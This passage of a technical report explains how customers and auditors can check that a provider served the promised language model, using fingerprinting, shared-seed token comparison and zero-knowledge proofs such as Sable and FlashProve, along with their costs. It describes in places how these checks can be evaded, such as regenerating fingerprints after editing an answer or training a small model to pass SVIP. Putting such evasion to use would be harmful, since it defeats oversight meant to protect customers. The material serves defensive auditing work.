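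*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's last hidden state at each position checked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers, so storing it in full would take 8,192 bytes per token. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest entries, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token.

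The auditor passes the text through the model, finds the 128 largest entries in the new hidden state and compares them with the values from the polynomial. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The answer passes if the exponents differ in at most 38 of the 128 entries and the mantissas are close wherever the exponents agree.

In the experiments, honest runs on different chips and with different attention software disagreed on at most 28 exponents. Substituting another model produced at least 125 disagreements, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the cut-offs after studying the errors in the same experiments. The results are good evidence of a wide gap between honest and altered runs, but they don't establish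 how often TOPLOC would wrongly flag honest answers if it checked many millions of them.

Smaller changes are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between runs in 8-bit and 16-bit formats, and they expect slight changes to prompts or weights to be hard to detect too. TOPLOC also doesn't show whether the promised model chose the tokens. A provider could use a small model to write the answer, then run the large one over the finished text to produce the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that any text will pass this way. A provider could therefore delete the word "not" from an answer, make new fingerprints and pass the check. The INTELLECT-2 project used TOPLOC together with separate checks on sampling.

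*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the designers of CoIn) describes checks that don't require re-running the model each time. It is for marketplaces where small companies rent out computing power to run open-weight models. The marketplace operator trains small networks to turn the promised model's hidden states for a prompt into a particular list of 128 numbers, the label. The networks learn from that model alone, so another model's hidden states should lead to the wrong label. For each check, the provider returns a compressed version of its hidden states, about 4 KB per request. The user's software completes the calculation and compares the result with the correct label.

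The correct label depends on a secret as well as the prompt. The platform gives the user the secret but gives the provider only an encoded form of it. In a version without secrets, a provider could work out the label and search for a set of numbers that produced it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Even with secrets, an attacker who collected 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, depending on the model, could train a smaller model to pass about half the time. The platform therefore has to change the secrets regularly and retrain the networks after roughly 80 to 120 million requests.

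SVIP wrongly flagged 3.49% of honest requests on average, and accepted fewer than 3% of those that a smaller model had handled. If a provider always uses the smaller model, a few dozen requests are enough to expose it. Occasional substitution is harder to detect. With Llama 3.1 70B as the promised model, 300 requests would produce about nine flags if all were honest, and about 12 if the provider used a smaller model for 1% of them. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test also uses only the hidden states for the prompt, so it does not cover the reasoning and answer that follow.

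### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on a way of sampling that many serving programs use. The software draws a random number, the noise, for each token in the vocabulary and calculates

total = score + temperature × noise

The software then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of −0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The totals are 1.5, 1.9 and 0.1, so the software picks the middle token. An auditor with the same seed gets the same noise and should pick the same token. If the provider's record shows the first token instead, the gap between the two tokens' totals is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4. If it shows the last token, the gap is 1.8. Rounding could reverse the order of totals as close as 1.90 and 1.89, but would hardly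 ever explain a gap of 1.8.

Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. The provider stores only the tokens and the seed. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the auditor. Karvonen and colleagues report detection as AUC, which is 1 if a score separates honest from altered runs perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. For a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. When only the stored values that attention uses were rounded to 8 bits, detection typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, because the altered model usually chose the same tokens as the original. A single request with long hidden reasoning would supply enough tokens for such a test.

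The shared seed leaves a dishonest provider very little room to cheat. Without it, an auditor can still check whether the tokens are about as probable as they should be, but a provider can adjust the temperature of a cheaper model until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler test did almost no better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Token-DiFR had more trouble with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when honest runs came from different chips. It could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, though it could when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues left one honest setup for this model out of their main results because it differed so much from the others. Someone therefore has to decide how much variation counts as honest, and a generous tolerance makes cheating harder to detect.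 Averages can also hide a single replaced word among thousands of correct ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using several scores, including some that give more weight to rare, large gaps.

Like TOPLOC, the companion method Activation-DiFR compares compressed hidden states, but it compresses them with a random projection, which combines all the entries into a few numbers. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but like TOPLOC, it can't show that the model chose the text.

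| Method | What the provider stores or sends | Models tested | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes per token | Four main models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters | One forward pass, 81 milliseconds in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model |
| SVIP | About 4 KB per request | Five models, from 13 to 70 billion parameters | Under 0.01 seconds per request, after training by the platform |
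| Token-DiFR | Only the tokens and the seed | Three models, from 8 to 30 billion parameters | One forward pass |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token to detect 8-bit attention values with an AUC of 0.999 | The same three models | One forward pass |

The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters. The DiFR experiments stopped at 512 tokens per answer and did not include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one. Ong and colleagues found that rounding differences grew moderately over 2,048 tokens, but hidden reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. An auditor of a large commercial service would need to measure how much honest runs vary on that service before trusting any cut-off.

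### Who can re-run an answer

The provider is in the best position to use these methods. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A provider that regularly compared its model's outputs with those of a trusted copy could have caught a fault like this much sooner, without an outside auditor.

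Customers of an open-weight model can download the weights and check the companies that host it. They have reason to, because in tests of companies hosting Kimi K2, an open-weight model, some achieved only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools. A customer can check answers requested at temperature zero without the seed, because the model should always pick the highest-scoring token. However, a dishonest host could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To check normal traffic, the customer needs the seed and the details of the host's sampling method.

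For a reasoning model, the auditor also needs the hidden reasoning as plain text. The model's scores for each answer token depend on all earlier tokens, including the hidden ones, so even an honest answer could look wrong if the auditor fed in only the question and the visible answer. A summary doesn't help, because the model did not generate the answer from it. With the full reasoning, the auditor could recount the billed tokens and use Token-DiFR to look for filler that the model would not have chosen. If a hidden instruction had made the model pad its own reasoning, the padding would pass this check, but the auditor could find the instruction in the recorded input.

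Latent reasoning would be harder to re-run. With a design like Coconut, the auditor would have to repeat the latent steps in order or obtain a record of every hidden state. Rounding differences could also build up from step to step, with no recorded tokens to realign the two runs.

An ordinary user of a closed model doesn't have the weights or the reasoning, and usually doesn't have the hidden prompt or the seed. Unless the provider agrees to share them or the user has the legal power to demand them, the user needs evidence that doesn't require access to the weights, such as a cryptographic proof or a re-run inside a sealed machine.

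## Proving an answer without revealing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that its committed model produced an answer and still keep the weights secret. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, write the claim as

y = f(x, w)

where f is the model's design, x the input, w the weights and y the output. The provider and the verifier both know f, x and y, but only the provider knows w. The verifier should be able to confirm the equation with far less work than running the model would take.

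### Checking without recomputing

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Each entry of a product AB combines a row of A with a column of B: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. With

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

the top-left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Freivalds' test checks such a product without repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 2). It multiplies B by r, which gives (17, 23), and then multiplies A by that result, which gives (63, 143). It then multiplies the claimed product by r and gets (63, 143) again. If the provider had changed the last entry of the product from 50 to 51, multiplying it by r would have given (63, 145), which doesn't match.

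The test saves no work for matrices this small. But for matrices with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, calculating the product the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million.

A wrong product can occasionally pass the test. In the example, the test multiplies the error in the last entry by the second number in r, so it would have missed the error if that number had been zero. If the verifier draws each number from q equally likely values, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/q.

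The provider must commit to its answer before it learns r, and every later step of the proof depends on the same rule. If the provider knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the second row of the product from (43, 50) to (45, 49) and still pass, because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143.

The verifier can't run Freivalds' test on a closed model, because one of the two matrices holds the secret weights. But the test uses those weights only in sums such as 5 × 1 + 6 × 2. If the provider can prove that those sums are right, the verifier doesn't need the individual weights.

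### Committing to the weights once

A provider can prove an answer without revealing the weights by using a polynomial commitment, which the security firm OtterSec compares to a hash for polynomials in *Unfaithful claims*. The provider commits to a polynomial and can later prove its value at any point without revealing the rest.

The provider first turns the weights into a polynomial that passes through them. For two weights, 5 and 7, the polynomial is

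5 × (1 − t) + 7 × t

For two weights, 5 and 7, the polynomial (1 − t) × 5 + t × 7 equals 5 at t = 0 and 7 at t = 1. At t = 3 it equals −2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 11, which is a weighted sum of the two weights. Each doubling of the number of weights adds one variable, so a million weights need about 20 variables.

The provider makes this commitment once per model. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, the provider reuses it for all users and commits separately to the intermediate results of each request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a client downloads one commitment for the model and then one proof for each request.

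A commitment that fixes the weights can still leak them over repeated use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for open-weight models that commits to the weights with an ordinary Merkle root. Each proof reveals 612 encoded values from every block of about 8 million weights. After roughly 19,000 proofs, a client would have enough values to solve for every weight. FlashProve uses a commitment that hides the weights, but according to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

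### Rewriting the model in integers

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, name real-valued arithmetic as one of the main obstacles to proving inference. Proof systems work with whole numbers and need every calculation to have a single correct result, but floating-point arithmetic on AI chips can give different results depending on the order of the additions.

The provider replaces each number in the model with a whole number and a scale. With a scale of 0.01, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924 at a scale of 0.0001. To return to the original scale, the provider divides by 100 and rounds to 19, which stands for 0.19. Without this step, the whole numbers would grow with every layer.

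Proof systems also keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, which stops values from growing without limit and lets the provider divide exactly. The provider could also use this to cheat. If the prime were 7, 3 × 4 = 12 would leave a remainder of 5, so a proof could "show" that 3 × 4 = 5.

The prime in Sable is 2,130,706,433, small enough for each value to fit in 32 bits of memory. A single sum in a layer can reach about a quarter of that size, so Solberg limits every quantity to ensure that no equation holds only because both sides leave the same remainder when divided by the prime. zkGPT and the earlier zkLLM use far larger primes, which easily leave room for any intermediate value but make the arithmetic slower.

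### Expressing each layer as equations

Each layer then becomes a set of equations that connect its inputs, weights and outputs. A plain matrix layer needs only one equation, which sets the output equal to the input times the weights, rescaled and rounded. Qu and colleagues use six equations for attention, covering the products that compare tokens, the largest score in each row, the exponentials, a division by their total, and the final product.

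The equations only have to confirm each result, so the provider doesn't need to prove how it found the result. For example, to show that 1,924 ÷ 100 rounds to 19, the provider supplies the 19 and proves that 2 × 1,924, or 3,848, is at least 100 × 37 and less than 100 × 39. Dividing those limits by 200 gives 18.5 and 19.5, so 19 is the nearest whole number.

Square roots, which appear in the layers that normalise a model's values, work the same way. To show that the square root of 150 rounds to 12, the provider proves that 4 × 150 = 600 lies between 23² = 529 and 25² = 625. Qu and colleagues need only a single range check for such a step, while some earlier systems imitated the whole calculation with hundreds or thousands of equations.

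They also combine neighbouring steps so that the provider rounds once instead of twice, which removed nearly 30% of the rounding checks in attention. This can't make the final rounding less accurate, because the provider now rounds the exact result of the combined calculation instead of an already rounded value.

### Proving the matrix products

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to calculate a long list of numbers for every matrix. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in the early 1990s, extends the random mixing so that the verifier needs only one value from each matrix.

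Take A and B again. The verifier picks a random number for the rows, say 2, and another for the columns, say 3. The provider treats the two rows of A as a polynomial, as it did with the weights 5 and 7 above, and finds its value at 2:

−1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6)

The columns of B at 3 give −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). If the provider mixes the rows and columns of the product AB with the same two numbers, it gets 100. The claim about the whole product has now become a claim about one sum:

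5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, and each round of sumcheck halves their number. Here a single round is enough:

1. The provider takes the line through 5 and 6, which is 5 + t, and the line through 8 and 10, which is 8 + 2t. It multiplies them and sends the result, g(t) = 40 + 18t + 2t².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random value for t, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144.
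4. The provider uses its commitments to prove that the two lines have the values 9 and 16 at t = 4. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the provider again changed the 50 to 51. The mixed value would be 106, so the provider would need a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 106, such as 40 + 24t + 2t². At t = 4 this equals 168, but the committed matrices still give 144. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so the verifier would accept the false claim only if it happened to pick one of them.

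A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Solberg gives the total chance of error as at most

number of rounds × highest power of t ÷ number of possible random values

With 12 rounds of quadratics and random values below Sable's prime, a false claim has about a one in 89 million chance of passing the check. This is too high if a provider can retry in private until one passes, so Sable draws its random values from a larger number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

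In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) explain that for a sum with 2ᵈ terms, the provider's work grows with 2ᵈ but the verifier's grows only with d. Multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × k matrix ordinarily takes n × m × k steps, while the provider's extra work to prove the result grows only with n × m + m × k. Matrix products account for most of the computation in running a model, but Qu and colleagues found that in zkGPT the bottleneck in proving it was the range checks for rounding.

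### Looking up the non-linear steps

Language models use exponentials in softmax, which appears in every attention layer, and in activation functions such as GELU, which control how strongly each value passes to the next step. Exponentials don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so the provider and the verifier share a public table of inputs and their correct outputs. The provider proves that every input–output pair it used is in the table. A table of whole numbers from zero up to some limit can also handle the range checks for rounding.

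Sun and colleagues use a neat identity to prove this for many lookups at once in zkLLM. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the provider looked up 2, 2 and 3. The provider commits to these values and to the number of times it used each entry: 0, 2 and 1. Only then does the verifier pick a random X and check that

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) = 0/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3)

At X = 1, both sides equal 11/12. If the provider had used 5 instead of the 3, no set of counts could make the two sides equal for all X, and a random X would almost certainly reveal the difference. To check input-output pairs, Sable uses another random value to combine each pair into a single number.

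With large models, this method could miss a forged value because the system keeps only remainders after division by a prime, p. If the provider used the same forged value exactly p times, its contribution would be a multiple of p and would disappear. A run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and counts each group separately.

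Tables can also become too large. For exponentials, a rule from school algebra helps:

e^−(1000a + b) = e^−1000a × e^−b

A table for every whole number from 0 to 999,999 would have a million entries, but if each number is split into two parts, two tables of 1,000 entries each can replace it. zkLLM splits its exponents in this way, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related method that breaks large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

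Softmax also has to make each row of results add up to 1. To do this, the provider in zkLLM subtracts a constant from each row of scores before taking exponentials. The constant itself is hard to verify, so the proof checks the total instead.

### Linking the layers

A provider could still run every layer correctly but feed one of them the wrong input. Many systems prevent this with the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier starts with a claim about the model's output. A sumcheck turns this into a claim about the last layer's input, which is also the previous layer's output. The process repeats backwards through the model until only claims about the input and the committed values remain.

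Shahabi, who works for Inference Labs, a developer of this kind of proof software, argues in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that neural networks suit this protocol because the provider commits only to the inputs and outputs and avoids a computationally intensive commitment at every step in between. In practice, language models need more commitments. Qu and colleagues also commit to rounded results and table lookups for each request, because these aren't simple sums or products of earlier values. This lets the provider check steps from different layers at the same time, since it no longer has to derive each rounded value from the one before.

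*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer its own proof and links the proofs with hashes. Each proof includes one commitment to the values entering the layer and another to the values leaving it. The verifier checks that each layer's outgoing commitment matches the next layer's incoming one. Separate machines can then prove layers in parallel. An auditor with little time could check only the layers where errors would affect the answer most, but this gives up the full guarantee, because a provider could cheat in an unchecked layer.

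### Making the proof non-interactive

So far, the verifier has had to send random numbers throughout the proof. A provider with millions of customers can't go through this exchange for every answer, and an outsider would have no reason to trust a recording of it, because the provider and a friendly verifier could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. Whenever the protocol needs a random number, the provider hashes everything it has sent so far, including its commitments, and uses the result. The verifier later repeats the hashing and checks that the numbers match. If the provider changes an entry in a matrix, the hash changes and the provider gets a new number. It therefore can't prepare a false row like (45, 49) for a number it already knows.

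However, the provider can make many attempts in private and send only one that succeeds. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, which takes into account a computational puzzle that makes each attempt require more computation. After 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of success would be at most about 2⁻³⁹, or one in 550 billion. This is close to the target Song set for *FlashProve-Next*.

The result is a file that anyone can check later without contacting the provider. Qu and colleagues point out that some competing systems for language models can't be converted in this way and require gigabytes of data to pass between the provider and the verifier.

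The messages must also hide the weights. In the sumcheck example, the polynomial g(t) and the values 9 and 16 reveal information about the matrices. Zero-knowledge versions add random polynomials, called masks, so that the messages look random but the checks still work. Sable doesn't add masks, which is one reason Solberg recommends it only for open-weight models.

### What acceptance means

At the end, the verifier holds five things:

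- the commitment to the weights;
- the architecture, including the scales, the tables and every other constant outside the weights;
- the input;
- the output;
- the proof.

If the verifier accepts, then, except for a tiny chance of error, some set of weights matches the commitment and produces this output from this input in this architecture. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the goal more simply, as proving that "each response was produced by that model". The two statements are equivalent only if the customer has good reason to link the commitment to the model's name.

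For an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. Customers of a closed model can't do this, but they can confirm that today's answer came from the same weights as last month's, or from the weights an auditor tested, as long as everyone uses the same published commitment. Solberg adds that the provider must not supply the commitment or the constants at the time of the check. A provider that could choose the tables could change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

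The proof must also be for the exact input. In Sable, the customer's software converts the text to tokens and must receive the full sequence, including any system prompt. If the provider secretly adds text at the beginning, its proof is for a different input and the verifier rejects it. NanoZK can work with a hash of the input, so an auditor can check the proof without reading a customer's prompt, though the provider still sees the prompt.

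Systems also differ in what counts as the output. A single pass over a finished reply gives the model's scores at every position, so one proof can cover all of the reply's tokens. Solberg also includes the stopping rule in the statement being proved, which prevents a provider from presenting a truncated reply as complete. FlashProve has no such rule, so its verifier would accept a truncated reply.

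### How close the integer model is to the original

The proof applies to the integer version of the model, which is similar but not identical to the 16-bit version that companies usually serve. Solberg measured the difference for Qwen2.5-32B on text from Wikipedia. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. About a third of the gap came from using 8-bit rounding for the numbers that attention compares.

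Two versions of a model that disagree at one position in seven will seldom write the same page of text, but they can still be about equally capable. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The most likely token in FlashProve's integer model differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, but Solberg notes that its developers did not run similar tests of capability.

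The lookup tables don't have to cause much of this loss. Wang found an average error of 0.026% for GELU using tables with 65,536 entries. Across three small models and two collections of text, the tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits is much coarser.

If a provider generates answers with the ordinary model and then tries to prove them with the integer version, the proof will often fail even if the provider is honest. The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version to customers, as Solberg proposes, and reporting how its accuracy compares with the original. FlashProve also has an optional, looser check for stored replies, which does not require every token to be the model's most likely token.

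The integer version can also fail to produce an answer. In Sable, if an intermediate value goes outside its permitted range, the calculation has no defined result, so even an honest provider can't make a proof. With an open-weight model, the customer can repeat the calculation to confirm that an out-of-range value is the reason there is no proof.

### Proving random choices

Most services choose tokens partly at random, so a full proof must also show that the provider made its random choices fairly. A provider that could pick the random seed could generate many replies and send the one it preferred, and all of them would be genuine outputs of the committed model.

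In Sable, the customer sends a random number with the request. The provider hashes it with the prompt, the sampling settings and the commitment to the weights to produce the seed. The rest of the token selection uses whole numbers. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier sampling example. At a temperature of 1, Sable would turn these into shares of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, for a total of 6,157. A draw of 0.70 gives 0.70 × 6,157, which rounds down to 4,309. This is past the first token's 4,096 but within the next 1,507, so only the second token satisfies the equations.

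Very unlikely tokens receive a share of zero, so the integer model can never choose them, although the original occasionally would. A provider could also fake a fault whenever it disliked the seed and wait for the customer to try again with a new number. Solberg suggests that customers count such refusals. FlashProve doesn't check sampling. By default, each of its proofs checks that one token was the model's most likely choice.

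### From image classifiers to language models

The first of these systems handled much smaller networks. zkCNN (2021) used sumcheck to prove the results of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It also changed the GKR protocol so that a layer could use committed weights directly. In the original protocol, the weights had to pass through every layer in between, which added a lot of computation.

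ZKML (2024) was more general. It translated many kinds of model into circuits for Halo2, an existing proof system, and searched for an efficient circuit layout. It could handle GPT-2, but Qu and colleagues report that one proof took over an hour.

zkLLM, also from 2024, introduced the lookup method and the treatment of softmax described above, and reached models with 13 billion parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* calls it a milestone for moving the field beyond image networks. zkGPT followed in 2025. Its single range checks for division and square roots made a non-interactive proof of GPT-2 possible in under half a minute on an ordinary server.

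Researchers disagree about how much of the inference these two systems proved. Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM as proving the entire inference process. But Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepProve* that zkLLM covered only particular components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token. They present their own system as the first to prove all the generated tokens efficiently, for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, the company behind DeepProve, so they have an interest in the comparison. The distinction still matters, because a customer who receives 1,000 tokens learns little from a proof that covers only one.

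Yang and colleagues split inference into reusable operations, each with its own proof method, so developers can combine them for new model designs. Sable and FlashProve appeared in November 2026. Sable proves complete replies, including random choices and the stopping rule, from models with about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, and Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters.

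## What proofs cost for large models

Proving an answer takes much more computation than generating it. The difference has historically been many orders of magnitude, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, but research groups have narrowed it over the past two years. In 2024 the largest language model with a published proof had 13 billion parameters, and by November 2026 Anthropic had tested FlashProve on one with 400 billion. Proving has also become faster, but it is hard to say how much because the published figures come from different machines and tasks.

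### Published speeds

In 2024, zkLLM proved inference for a model with 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes, a figure repeated in *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a developer's survey of the field. A year later, zkGPT proved inference for GPT-2, a far smaller model, in about 25 seconds.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that both systems prove a single forward pass. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes to generate, and each pass depends on all the text so far. If a provider proved every pass separately, it would prove the early tokens again and again. Even with an empty prompt, it would prove 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens in total. Newer systems prove the whole sequence at once after the reply is finished, so they handle each token only once.

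In DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues prove that the finished sequence is correct. A proof that followed the generation step by step would either grow with the square of the reply's length or have to simulate the computer's memory, which takes a lot of computation. At DeepProve's speeds, a 1,000-token reply takes about six minutes to prove for GPT-2 and 12 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

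The table also includes VerInf, an open-source system. Its figures come from 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news article that describes FlashProve's technical report in detail.

| System | Date | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes for one forward pass | – | – | – |
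| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds for one forward pass | – | – | One server |
| DeepProve | May 2026 | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds | – |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | – | – | – | One H100 |
| VerInf | Before FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | One DGX Spark |
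| Sable | November 2026 | About 32 billion parameters | 92 seconds for about 4,000 tokens | – | – | One GPU |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB per request | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | One H100 and 24 CPU cores |

VerInf and FlashProve are the easiest to compare because both proved the same model. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and FlashProve ran on an H100, a data-centre chip, so some of the difference in speed comes from the hardware. The hardware doesn't explain why VerInf's proof is about 5,000 times larger. VerInf's proof also took longer to check than to make. Anyone with the public Llama weights and a suitable machine could re-run 1,000 tokens in far less time than the check took.

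Other rows differ in what the system proves. Sable's time of 92 seconds is shorter than FlashProve's 223, but Sable does not yet hide the weights. Solberg has not yet built the zero-knowledge mode, which will add computation. The 92 seconds also exclude about 24 minutes of compiling, which each machine has to do once.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single processor core, without describing the test setup. At that speed, 1,000 tokens would take almost 42 hours, though a real service would use more than one core.

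The same article covers Attestable, an Israeli company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Attestable says that experts had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs of inference impossible and that it has solved the problem. It labels its benchmarks as alpha results and describes its 16,000-token window and its use of whole numbers in matrix products as temporary limits. The window matters most for reasoning models, and it is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's.

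OpenLLM's main reported advances are smaller proofs and less computation to check them. Yang and colleagues also report better numerical accuracy. They describe its speed as competitive with that of interactive protocols, without the back-and-forth messages that those require.

For small models, checking a proof already takes almost no time. Wang estimates that NanoZK's proofs for a 12-layer model take about 22 milliseconds to check one after another, or 2 milliseconds in parallel. For large models, making the proof takes most of the computation.

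### How FlashProve works at scale

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic published it on 2 November 2026 and, according to Constantin, describes it as "intermediate progress". The team tested it on Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. They took a public version with weights rounded to 4 bits and converted it to whole-number arithmetic.

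The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes. Pogorelec reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests and that each client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment. That number of requests fits Solberg's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment if each batch holds 24 requests. Spread over so many requests, the 39 minutes add almost no time to each one.

The provider sends each reply first and proves it later. Separate hardware repeats the calculation from a full record of the request and produces the proof. Customers don't have to wait for the proof, but they may act on a manipulated reply before the check exposes it, and the check can't undo a leak if the reply revealed a secret.

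Much of the speed comes from the design of Llama 4 Maverick. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks one of them to run alongside a separate shared expert that always runs. Processing a token uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve proves only the calculations that involve them. Proving the calculations for all 400 billion would take about 24 times as much matrix work. A dishonest provider could run the wrong expert, so the proof also covers the router's choice, without revealing which expert it picked.

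A dense model gets no such saving because it uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would have about four times as many active parameters as Llama 4 Maverick, although it is much smaller overall. Maverick's 17 billion active parameters are therefore a better guide to the difficulty of the proof than its 400 billion total parameters.

Batching also speeds up proving. Proving one request alone takes about 58 seconds (17.6 tokens per second), while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request (110 tokens per second). The requests in a batch share the queries that check the weight commitment, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at once. Larger batches add little speed. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, but the project's own guide describes that size as unreliable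 on a chip with 80 GB of memory.

The weights take up about 232 GB, nearly three times what that GPU can hold. FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time. A single GPU can then produce the proof if the host has about 290 GB of memory.

### How many output tokens one proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request's 1,024-token window, including the prompt, so it is not the rate at which FlashProve checks a reply. In the main test, according to 智东西's account of the technical report, each proof covered only the first output token and showed that the committed model gave it the highest score.

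If a proof covers only the first token, a provider could generate that token with the promised model and the rest with a cheaper one. The team therefore also tested proofs that checked every token of the reply, and these took no measurably longer to make. The main proof already covers a forward pass over the whole window, so the extra work is mostly comparing scores.

In that test, FlashProve proved 39.1 reply tokens per second. If the windows and proving time were the same as in the main test, about 360 of each 1,024 tokens were reply tokens and the rest were prompt tokens. This lower figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know how long a reply takes to prove, but it varies with prompt length.

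### The bill for proving everything, or a sample

At 110 tokens per second, a million tokens take

1,000,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 9,090 seconds

or about 2.5 hours on one H100. If the chip rented for $3 an hour, an assumed price, the proof would cost about $7.60. Counting only reply tokens at 39.1 per second, a million would take about 7.1 hours and cost about $21.

In one use that Anthropic proposes, a company could prove, before releasing a software patch, that a named model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and had found none. For important software, a few dollars is a small price for such a proof. But a million tokens would fill 977 windows, so the proofs would come to about 18 GB. Checking them one by one at 17 seconds each would take 4.6 hours. A single thread takes only 21 seconds per proof, so a machine with 24 threads might finish sooner by checking many proofs at once,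 if it has enough memory.

Proving every reply of a large service is another matter. On average, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used serving program, took for the same requests. At the heaviest load tested, the figure was about 94. If a provider proves only a share of its replies, the increase in its computing bill is

share of replies proved × overhead

If proving a reply costs 72 times as much as generating it, proving 1% of replies adds 72% to the bill, and proving 0.1% adds about 7%. If it costs 94 times as much, the increases are 94% and about 9%.

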